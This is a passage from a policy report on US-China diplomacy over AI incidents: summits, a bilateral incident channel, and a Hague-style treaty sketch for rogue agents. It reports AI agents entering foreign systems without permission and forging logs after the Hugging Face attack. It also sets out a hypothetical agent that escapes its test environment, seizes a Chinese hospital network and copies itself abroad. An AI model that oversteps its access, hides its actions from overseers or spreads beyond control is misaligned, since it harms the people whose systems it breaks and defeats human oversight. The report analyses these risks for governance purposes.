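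In the German, Australian and Hugging Face cases, American agents entered the systems of organizations that were American or in countries allied with the United States. An ally can call the company responsible and expect an answer. Because none of the cases was between rivals, they are weak evidence of how Washington would treat a Chinese agent in an American network, or how Beijing would treat an American agent in a Chinese one.

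The US government mostly left prevention to the companies. At the end of September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a Romanian report by Mediafax based on Reuters, gives the deadlines the companies later accepted. By 31 December 2026 each company must form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce controls meant partly to stop models from gaining unexpected access to digital or technical systems. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum standards for those controls.

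### Blaming a rival

Most of the accusations the United States and China have made against each other over AI concern what people did with it. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that hackers had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations around the world and had got into a few. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Attribution* means establishing who carried out an intrusion and whether a state directed it.

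By Anthropic's account, Claude did most of the work but people chose the targets. Those people operated Claude and had authorized what it did, so it was not a rogue agent, even though Anthropic had never agreed to this use. Judging by this case, an agent's origin also seems a poor guide to who is responsible for it, because the model was American and Anthropic, which made it, blamed China.

Other accusations concerned theft. By the time Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In June Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of building its Kimi K3 model with the help of *distillation*, which means training a model on the output of a larger and more expensive one,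 in this case Anthropic's Fable. Distillation can reduce a company's lead without anyone breaking into its systems.

On 20 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told the television channel CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report of the interview, mentions no particular model, attack or victim. Bessent did not quite accuse Beijing, although it is easy to hear his remark that way. He may have meant attacks that the Chinese state had ordered, attacks by criminals who had picked a Chinese model because it was cheap, or even attacks by agents acting by themselves.

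Each government also suspected that warnings about AI were helping the other. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI. He argued that this would need cooperation between the United States and China, though he also wanted to keep China from becoming the dominant AI power. Trump dismissed fears that AI threatened humanity's survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States.

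Some people in China thought their country had not met the danger yet. Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, said that Chinese developers might need to speed up to reach the level where they could feel the risks too. Thorbecke thinks this is the wrong lesson. The Chinese government was more concerned than its media. In September it published its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance over whether this could exceed human control. It also released an English version, which Thorbecke thinks was aimed at Western readers.

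In mid-November a series of technical failures in the United States again raised the question of who was to blame. One outage affected hundreds of millions of Microsoft users worldwide. A nationwide halt to air travel disrupted more than 18,000 flights, and banking and national security systems also had trouble. On 17 November Senator Josh Hawley said the administration should brief lawmakers so they could tell the public what was going on.

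The next day the top US intelligence official said that the failures were separate and associated with maintenance and technical changes, and that they were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026) reports a likely explanation from cybersecurity experts, that companies were hurrying to patch software flaws that AI tools had been finding faster than before. If so, AI contributed to the outages indirectly rather than through an attack.

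The official probably ruled out a foreign attack because someone had suspected one. But no public evidence supported the suspicion, and it did not become an accusation. The timing may have helped, because Trump was about to meet the Chinese president. It probably also helped that American officials could examine the systems themselves and did not need a foreign government to explain what had happened.

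### The summits in Beijing and Washington

Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, met three times between May and November 2026. The first meeting was in Beijing in mid-May, when relations were poor. Washington had recently sanctioned three Chinese firms for providing satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. It had also sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, and Beijing had ordered companies not to comply.

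On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their countries would now begin a formal dialogue on how to govern it (South China Morning Post, 2026). Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit as a whole. The White House presented a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the relationship. Both claimed to have agreed on "strategic stability", but they meant different things by it.

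By early September the incidents at Hugging Face and the German website had made the dialogue more urgent. Two people who knew of the plans told Reuters that it would take place in the middle of the month, with Bessent leading the American side. These would be the two countries' first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Washington wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor cyberattacks directed by AI. It had also raised the idea of asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and to share information that could prevent such attacks.

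Part of the agenda was less friendly. American officials worried that China would develop a model as capable of cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos, and they wanted to complain about distillation. They were therefore preparing to discuss AI attacks both as a shared danger and as a possible threat from China.

A White House official denied that any AI meeting was planned for mid-September, which was true only in a narrow sense, if at all. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent met Chinese officials on the weekend of 19 and 20 September and concentrated on creating a channel for AI incidents. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, apparently referring to these talks. Trump was still rejecting guardrails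 in public.

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Before the summit, Trump wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and that this was also China's position. At the White House, Xi did not sound as if he wanted to leave it there. He said that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He also said that they should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, as Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’: China outlines takeaways from Xi-Trump's Washington summit* reports. The latter remark was probably partly a complaint about American chip controls.

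The two governments then published separate statements that match almost word for word. Both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by or in November. Both also announced an *incident channel*, a line on which each country would alert the other to serious AI incidents. The White House called it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese government called it a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *Urgent* (2026), the first report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, contains the same two commitments but no further detail about them.

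"SI" stands for "super intelligence", a name that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the ministry said it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", but it kept using "artificial intelligence". The disagreement over the name did no harm, but in November Washington again announced agreements that Beijing did not confirm, this time about more than terminology.

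The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. It also mentioned that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. A separate military line could matter if an AI incident looked like the start of an attack.

### What the channel might carry

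Neither statement specified which incidents would be serious enough to report or what one government would have to tell the other. An AI channel would need to deal with events that engineers notice first. That makes it different from the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, to which some people compared it, because that line was for two leaders trying to avoid a nuclear war.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Incidents like those at Hugging Face and the Australian portal would have qualified if the victims had been Chinese. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that he expected a higher threshold, with the governments concentrating on serious physical or economic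 harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital.

Under Chan's threshold, Washington might never have to report an agent that entered a Chinese system and did little damage. Triolo's threshold would require it to report many minor but embarrassing incidents to a rival, and some of the reports would reveal which American companies had lost control of their models.

Triolo also pointed out that the governments could not report incidents they did not know about, so each would first need a domestic system that required its large AI companies to report serious ones. Each would then need technical staff to run the channel. He thought the channel might remain useful when relations were tense, but only if both sides could protect the sensitive information that passed through it.

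Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She thought both leaders should hear quickly about either kind if it affected nuclear command systems or something equally critical. A government might not know which kind it was facing when it had to decide whether to call.

Thorbecke doubts that such crisis lines work when they are needed. When the Pentagon tried to call Chinese officials on one during the 2023 crisis over a Chinese spy balloon, Beijing declined the call. A channel for incidents also helps only after something has gone wrong. She would prefer companies and researchers to exchange information about risks directly, because regulators may not keep up with the technical details. But that would mean asking companies to share this information with competitors that one of their governments had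 just accused of theft.

Others thought the September agreement was about as much as the two governments could manage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the United States was ahead in AI but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which complicated any cooperation. He still expected talks to help each government understand the risks and gain some confidence in the other.

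On 10 November Bessent set out the American plans in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. The dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He repeated that the two governments had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents, but VOA noted that he did not say whether it was operating. He told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

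### The week of the Shenzhen meeting

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. Existing rules restricted direct sales to China, but Chinese companies could get around them by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The new rules aimed to stop this.

China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

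Chinese buyers could still get licences for the H200, the second-best AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Bessent said they were ordering few because China was trying to develop its own chips. On 20 November Trump said he wanted China to get only older chips and would accept it getting none, though he added that China would then make its own.

The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, in southern China, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it always remains under human control. The account does not mention guardrails, military uses of AI, the incident channel or the chip rules.

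The American side eventually claimed a good deal more. On the day of the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. He apparently told the television network NBC later that he and Xi had agreed on having at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what these would be. This comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a financial news report that may not give his exact words.

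His remarks in Washington the next day are better documented. He told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, treats this as a significant change, because Trump had insisted that regulation would help China take the lead. Nobody explained what the guardrails would require, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country.

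Bessent announced a second agreement in his CNBC interview the same day. He said the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. He counted this among the trip's main achievements and said competition over AI would not affect it.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the military agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to approve every strike. It also notes that Xi made a narrower agreement with President Biden in November 2024 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more, but only his side has described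 it.

Xi may well have agreed to all of this in the meeting. "Human control" is broad enough to include both guardrails and a rule about military operations, and Beijing may have preferred not to publish commitments before officials had worked out the details. But Trump and Bessent also had reasons to present a vague conversation as firm agreement. Their trip had produced few concrete results, and the country they returned to was recovering from the outages. Beijing has not confirmed the two agreements, so they remain American descriptions of what Xi said.

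### What exists in writing

The September statements are the firmest written basis for cooperation on AI incidents, but they are parallel announcements by two governments, not a signed treaty. They commit each country to take part in a dialogue and establish a channel, but do not require either to keep its agents out of the other's systems, report incidents, help investigate them or compensate victims.

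It is unclear whether the channel is operating. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times reported that the governments had agreed in principle to explore a way to notify each other, and that its scope and operation remained unclear. That is a weaker commitment than the September promise to establish one. The dialogue's progress is almost as unclear. Both governments had scheduled an exchange for November, and Bessent had expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance it, but the Chinese account of that meeting does not mention a session.

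Xinhua reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. Xi also praised their cooperation on illegal drugs, the return of illegal immigrants, and telephone and online fraud. In these areas, each government pursues private offenders whom the other also wants to stop, and officials already handle actual cases.

Sun Chenghao, an international security specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought the summits should be judged by whether the leaders' agreements became working arrangements, so that presidents did not have to step into every dispute. Trump and Xi expected to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

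## Would rogue AI agents be a common nuisance or a rival's weapon?

The hijacking treaties set out what a country must do with a hijacker who lands there. Whether Washington and Beijing could agree on a similar duty for AI agents depends partly on who would have to carry it out, and not everyone involved in a hijacking has an equivalent when an AI agent goes rogue.

### Matching the parties

The rogue agent corresponds to the hijacker, the developer's country corresponds to the state where the aircraft is registered, and the country whose computers run the agent corresponds to the state where the aircraft lands. The table gives the other matches and the main difference in each case.

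| Hijacking | AI agents | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacker | Rogue agent | Can exist in many copies at once |
| State of registration | Developer's country | One agent may use models from several developers |
| Landing state | Country whose computers run the agent | Often the developer's country too |
| Arrest | Isolating the agent or shutting it down | Copies elsewhere keep running |
| Return of the hijacker | Handing over logs and a preserved copy | The sender can keep a copy as well |
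| Return of the aircraft | Deleting stray copies of the model | Hard for anyone else to check |
| Trial | Investigating the developer and the operator | They did not intend the act |
| Asylum | Nothing | |

The landing state is the weakest part of the analogy, because a hijacker could not seize an aircraft abroad while staying at home, but an AI agent can do the equivalent. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal presumably kept running on computers that OpenAI owned or rented. If these were in the United States, the country was both the state of registration and the landing state, and Australia was only the victim. Custody is then easier than it was with hijackers, because the developer can switch the agent off without a foreign government's help. But the victim may not know whom to ask to do this.

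Custody becomes a problem if the agent copies itself onto foreign computers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine an agent that spreads copies of itself through scattered data centres and steals money to pay for its expansion. According to public accounts, the incidents described earlier did not go that far.

Even identifying the offender can be difficult. *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, notes that agents have no bodies and can copy themselves, split and merge. It distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties each action to a responsible person or company, from "thick" identification, which tells one agent from another. A treaty would mainly need thin identification, since its purpose would be to find someone who can stop the agent and answer for it.

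Punishment would also work differently for AI agents. Landes found that arrests and prison sentences were associated with fewer hijackings, but there is little reason to expect that shutting down one agent would improve another's behavior. The threat of fines or lost business might make an agent's developer more careful. The developer can also correct every copy it controls, which nobody could do with hijackers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, lists coordinated corrective updates among practical ways for countries to cooperate.

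Rogue AI agents would not raise the question of asylum, which did the most to delay the accord between the United States and Cuba. A runaway agent faces no persecution at home, and no community of exiles will demand that a government protect it.

Writers on AI governance have borrowed more from civil aviation's institutions than from its hijacking treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews several proposals that would combine features of ICAO and other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. An older argument about cybercrime uses the aviation security treaties directly. According to this argument, air travel and computer networks are both decentralized and interdependent, and early legal cooperation made flying safer and therefore more valuable, which gave governments a reason to cooperate further. That pattern may be harder to repeat with AI,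 because the United States and China are each trying to depend less on the other's technology.

### The case for a shared interest

In April 2026 three American researchers went to Shanghai and Beijing to argue that *loss of control*, when AI becomes too autonomous and capable for people to oversee and correct reliably, threatens both the United States and China. One of them, Steven Kelly, works at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) write that neither country can manage such risks alone and that cooperating is not a concession. They also report finding a basis for structured talks. They don't record what any Chinese official told them, so their account is better evidence of their own argument than of Beijing's position.

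*AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese authors from an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, makes a similar case about people who misuse AI. Kyle Chan argues that both countries want to protect their infrastructure from terrorists and criminals, and that their laboratories produce most of the best models. He proposes common safety guidelines to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker looks for the least restrictive model in either country. Hijackers did much the same when they chose where to land.

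Qi Haotian, who mostly agrees with Chan, would start with small measures aimed at particular dangers, so officials could build trust through practice. Zheng Lefeng doubts two countries are enough. Controls on nuclear materials helped keep the bomb from terrorists, but AI is cheap, easy to copy and already in commercial use everywhere. He therefore wants an understanding between Washington and Beijing to lead to wider agreements.

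Their argument applies less well to rogue agents than to terrorists. Neither government has a stake in a terrorist's success, but a rogue agent may come from a company that its government is counting on to win the AI competition. To report the agent, the government has to admit that one of its leading companies lost control. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds growing agreement on four dangers but calls unpredictable autonomous systems the most debated of them.

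### Testing the five conditions

The first condition for cooperation on hijacking was that hijacking harmed both sides. Rogue AI agents could also harm both the United States and China, because both run hospitals, banks and power grids on software that an agent could break into. But most of the incidents disclosed in 2026 involved American agents, and China was not a known victim of any incident described earlier. American companies may have more capable agents or disclose more incidents, but in either case an agreement would burden the two countries unevenly.

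The model used earlier for hijacking can show how uneven, with one change. A duty to prosecute hijackers burdened the country that received them, whereas a duty to report and stop rogue agents would mainly burden the country they came from. Suppose an agreement prevents all harm from agents crossing between two countries. A country accepts it when

d × n(out) < c × n(in) + r × n(out)

Here n(out) is the number of a country's agents that enter its rival's systems, and n(in) is the number of the rival's agents that enter the country's own systems. The harm to the country from reporting one incident, through embarrassment and lost secrets, is d, and the harm from one incoming agent is c. The last term, r, is the expected harm if the rival government mistakes an accident for an attack and retaliates.

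Suppose d is 1, c is 3, and ten American agents enter Chinese systems for every Chinese agent that enters an American one. If r is zero, China gives up 1 and saves 30, so it accepts. The United States gives up 10 and saves 3, so it refuses, much as it refused to exchange hijackers in 1961. But if r is more than 0.7, the United States accepts as well. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a country whose agents cause most of the trouble may still want an agreement if it fears being blamed for an attack it did not order.

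The second condition was that the offender had little strategic value. A rogue agent has none as a refugee, but it may be valuable as technology. If an American agent copied its own model onto a Chinese server, a Chinese laboratory could study or use the technology that Washington accuses Chinese companies of trying to steal. The copy would be more like the Electra, which Cuba held until it got its own property back, than like Oquendo, the man who hijacked the plane to Havana. Hendrycks and colleagues add that armed forces want the abilities that make these systems dangerous, such as hacking. A government might therefore want to keep a captured agent, or send out one of its own and call it an accident.

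The third condition, that someone can identify and detain the offender, was often not met in 2026. Channel 4 News reported that the Australian breach happened in June, but OpenAI did not discover it until August and told the Australian government in September. The agents that attacked Hugging Face forged logs, so even a full record may be misleading.

An agent's ability to copy itself makes the problem worse. A safe haven could protect only the hijackers who reached it, so every other country that prosecuted hijackers still reduced their number. But if one copy of an agent survives in a country unwilling to shut it down, it can spread again to all the others. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced AI chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists. Tracking might narrow the search for a large model, which needs many such chips, but it would not show what each chip is running.

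The fourth condition, that states keep some discretion, is the easiest to meet. The September statements leave each government almost completely free to decide what to report. A stricter agreement could still let a country choose how to stop an agent and which parts of its logs to disclose.

The fifth condition was that the talks stayed separate from other disputes, and here the record is poor. The first AI dialogue became part of the trade talks that Bessent held in New York with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, according to 최's *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*, a Korean report based on the South China Morning Post. Disagreements over the scope and timing of AI talks had already delayed them after the May summit. Washington also tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. These events fit the view of Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council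 official, who said at a panel discussion reported by VOA that the September results might be close to the most the relationship could accommodate. But the two governments kept talking about AI throughout.

### A digital precedent with Russia

Rivals have cooperated against digital offenders before. REvil was a gang that locked companies' files and demanded payment to release them. In 2021 it attacked the meat producer JBS and the software company Kaseya, through which it reached as many as 1,500 businesses. Several members lived in Russia, which was in effect a safe haven because its constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens and its police rarely pursued hackers who attacked only foreigners.

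President Biden raised the attacks with President Putin in Geneva that June and again by telephone in July. Their governments then began expert talks, in which the Americans passed on information about suspects. On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had acted on an American request and searched 25 addresses linked to 14 suspected members. An American official said that one of those arrested was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline, which had disrupted fuel supplies in the eastern United States. Russia kept the suspects and began to prosecute them itself, as a duty to extradite or prosecute would have required.

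Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. In April a Russian official said Washington had withdrawn from the talks on cybersecurity and closed the channel. Russian prosecutors focused on stolen payment data rather than the attacks on American companies. In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four of the men to prison terms of four and a half to six years. In June 2025 another court sentenced four others to five years and released them for time already served.

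By contrast, Poland, a US ally, arrested a Ukrainian member of REvil, Yaroslav Vasinskyi, in October 2021 and extradited him to the United States. An American court later sentenced him to 13 years and seven months for his part in the attacks, including the one on Kaseya.

Some observers suspected that Russia had made the arrests to gain something in its dispute with the West over Ukraine. The timing fits, since Russian troops were already massing on the border, but it does not prove the motive. If the observers were right, Russia gave up the hackers because arresting them was briefly more useful in bargaining than letting them harass its rivals, and that kind of cooperation lasts only as long as the bargaining.

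Cooperation to stop an agent might survive a dispute between governments better than cooperation to prosecute a gang. A trial takes years and needs foreign evidence, so a breakdown in relations can ruin it at any point. Shutting down an agent may take minutes, and a later dispute does not undo it. But establishing what the agent did would still take time and require the two governments to exchange evidence. The REvil case suggests that they may stop doing so just when relations become dangerous.

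### Accident or attack

A hijacker usually made it clear that he controlled the aircraft, but not whether a government had sent him. The victim of an AI agent may not know who controls it, or whether anyone does. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the think tank GovAI, asked Channel 4 News what would happen if an American agent hacked a Chinese website, or the other way round. She thinks each government needs a way to convince the other that the agent acted on its own. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, called the possibility "really terrifying" because two countries with little trust in each other would not know whether a model had malfunctioned or somebody had attacked them.

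A government can use a communication channel to explain itself, but its rival may not believe the explanation. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers a hotline a step in the right direction but finds it unclear how either side would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

Each side would start out suspicious of the other. Sean Cairncross, the White House's cyber director until November 2026, blamed China for Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two hacking campaigns against American targets, and called them "the most egregious examples of China's audacity". The National's *US cyber director who called Iran a ‘perpetual bad cyber actor’ departs* (2026) notes that Beijing denies sponsoring cyberattacks. If Beijing told an American official that a Chinese AI agent had escaped, the official would probably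 remember those denials.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe another reason for governments to be suspicious. They argue that rivals will sabotage a country's AI project if it seems close to producing an AI powerful enough to dominate them, or if the country seems close to losing control of that AI. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, by analogy with the nuclear standoff, and expect the threat of sabotage to restrain every country. The methods range from spying and secretly spoiling a model's training to open cyberattacks on data centres and, at the extreme, missile strikes.

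If they are right, fear of rogue AI can divide rivals as well as unite them, because it gives a country a reason to attack the laboratories of a rival that might lose control of its AI. They note that training often fails for ordinary reasons, which would hide sabotage. An accident could also be mistaken for sabotage. They want governments to make clear in advance which actions they would take, and to allow inspections so that rivals do not have to rely on spying. But they infer this standoff largely from states' incentives. Their main example of covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, rather than an attack on an AI laboratory.

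In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller argues that threats of punishment deter covert attacks poorly because the victim may not know whom to punish. He also stresses that leaders act on what they believe a rival can do, whether or not it is true. A government that mistakes an accident for the start of an attack could therefore do as much damage as one that correctly identifies an attack.

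China has also objected to crisis lines in principle. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, recalled in an interview quoted in ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read* that her Chinese counterparts wanted concessions in return for a hotline. They also argued that protection against accidents would encourage the United States to take more risks. That argument has some merit for AI, since a laboratory might test its agents less cautiously if it knew that its government could explain a mistake. Beijing agreed to an incident channel in September, which suggests that its position has softened, at least on AI.

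### An agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose an American laboratory is testing an agent on a difficult programming task. The agent looks outside its test environment for more computing power, finds a flaw in remote-access software and enters the network of a hospital group in Chengdu. To keep its access, it changes the administrators' passwords. The hospitals lose access to their patient records, postpone operations and send ambulances elsewhere. Nobody in the American government ordered this or knows about it.

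| Time | What Beijing knows | What Washington knows | What a working channel adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | Perhaps that some hospitals have a computer failure | Nothing | Nothing |
| One day | Someone broke in through computers in the United States | What China has said in public | Beijing can send technical details, and Washington can start a search |
| One week | The intruder was highly automated, but its sponsor is unclear | The laboratory may have found its agent | Washington can name the laboratory, confirm the shutdown and send evidence |

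**After one hour**, neither government has anything useful to tell the other, because a channel between them can be no faster than the companies' own monitoring. Hospital staff may think an update has gone wrong, which was the official explanation for several of the American outages in November. The laboratory probably does not know the cause either. OpenAI took a week after the end of the Hugging Face attack to find that its own agents had probably carried it out.

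**After one day**, Chinese investigators have traced the intrusion to rented computers in the United States. That proves little, because criminals and foreign intelligence services can rent them too. Without a channel between the two governments, Beijing may publicly accuse Washington. Washington would honestly deny it, but Beijing would have no more reason to believe the denial than Washington had to believe Guevara's in 1961. If a patient has died, Beijing will also be under pressure at home to respond.

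With a channel, Beijing can privately send the addresses of the computers and the times of the intrusion. American officials can then ask cloud companies and AI laboratories to check their records. The channel would help most here, because it could stop the agent days earlier and give both governments a reason to delay accusations. But Beijing has to be willing to show how much it can detect, and someone on the American side needs the authority to act. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, said the real questions were how the text would define an incident and who would be at each end of the line.

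**After one week**, the laboratory may have found the agent without any help. Without a channel between Washington and Beijing, the laboratory might publish an apology, but by then Beijing may have retaliated or committed itself to the view that the attack was deliberate. With a channel, Washington can explain what happened before public positions become hard to change.

Beijing would still need a reason to believe the explanation. Records of the agent's original task would help, as would signs that it had also tried to enter American systems. A warning would be more convincing if Washington sent it before Beijing asked. None of this would be proof, because a government could stage an accident. But it would need a laboratory's staff to cooperate and stay silent.

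Public distrust could make the explanation harder to accept. During the November outages, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero" information linking the failures to each other or to a hostile actor. But the Los Angeles Times' *White House taps Kirsten Davies as cyber chief after outages rattle Americans* (2026) reports that even firm allies of Trump accused the administration of lying or hiding information. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt American assurances that many Americans would not accept.

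The worst case is that the agent has left a copy in a third country. Washington could tell Beijing in good faith that the laboratory had shut the agent down, and the next day the copy could attack the hospitals again. Beijing would probably conclude that Washington had lied. American officials would therefore be wise to say only that they had stopped the copies they knew about.

### What a Hague-type text would need

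The following terms are this report's sketch, not a government proposal. They adapt the Hague Convention's approach to hijacking so that it covers AI agents that cross borders.

1. **Incident.** An AI agent enters or interferes with a computer system in another member country without permission from the system's owner. It does not matter why the agent did so or whether anyone instructed it.
2. **Shut down or assist.** The country where the agent is running must stop it, or give another member the help it needs to stop it.
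3. **Notice.** A government that learns of a serious incident must tell the affected country within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72.
4. **Evidence.** Members must preserve the logs and an isolated copy of the agent, and share what is necessary to establish what happened.
5. **Foreign models.** A member that finds a copy of another country's model must not use it for its own purposes, and must delete it after the investigation.
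6. **Companies.** Each member must require its AI companies to monitor their agents and report serious incidents to it.

The first term follows the Hague Convention in applying regardless of motive. If the duties applied only to accidents, the two governments would have to agree that an incident was an accident before anyone had to stop the agent. Under this definition, they have to stop the agent first and can argue later about who sent it.

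Intelligence agencies would almost certainly want an exemption for their own operations, as the hijacking conventions exempt military, customs and police aircraft. This would leave a serious gap, but the treaty would still be useful. A government that claimed its own operation was an accident would be claiming that the treaty applied, so it would have to stop the operation and hand over evidence. It could forge the evidence, but lying would be harder than it would be without the treaty.

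The choice in the second term resembles the choice between extraditing a hijacker and prosecuting him. China would have to either let American engineers into a Chinese data centre to remove an American agent or shut the agent down itself. An outsider might find it hard to tell whether a government had really complied, as with the Hague Convention's duty to submit a case to prosecutors.

The 72-hour limit has some basis in New York's law on advanced AI, which, the GCSP commentary notes, sets a notification period of about 72 hours. The commentary proposes a similar limit for a common standard. Three days is too long for a hospital to wait for a first warning, so the sketch also has a shorter limit. Both limits start only when someone discovers the incident. In the Australian case, a 24-hour rule would have brought the warning forward from September to August, but not to June. The sketch therefore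 also makes governments responsible for monitoring by companies.

Sharing evidence would probably be the hardest part to negotiate. From logs, a rival could learn how a model works, what a laboratory is testing and which weaknesses the laboratory has found in other people's software. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are so closely connected that checking an arms control agreement would expose military and economic secrets. An investigation of one incident needs much less access than permanent monitoring, but even that access could expose such secrets.

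*Physical AI* recommends common incident categories and compatible event records, with protection for sensitive information. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect a facility and report only whether the facility had followed the rules. They call the idea speculative. Both governments would also have to trust the inspecting system, which may be hard soon after another AI system has escaped.

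Another approach would be to build the rules into the agents. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that follow their users' instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. That could stop an official or a company from using them for a forbidden attack. It would do less about rogue agents, which might ignore the treaty as they might ignore any other instruction.

Kyle Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times. The sketched agreement would require less than such a treaty, because it would not limit what either country may build. The United States and China could begin with an exchange of notes, as the United States and Cuba did in 1973. But their agreement would not oblige a third country to delete a copy of an agent from its servers. That country might keep the copy for the same reasons that Algeria and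 others once sheltered hijackers, or simply because it wants the model.
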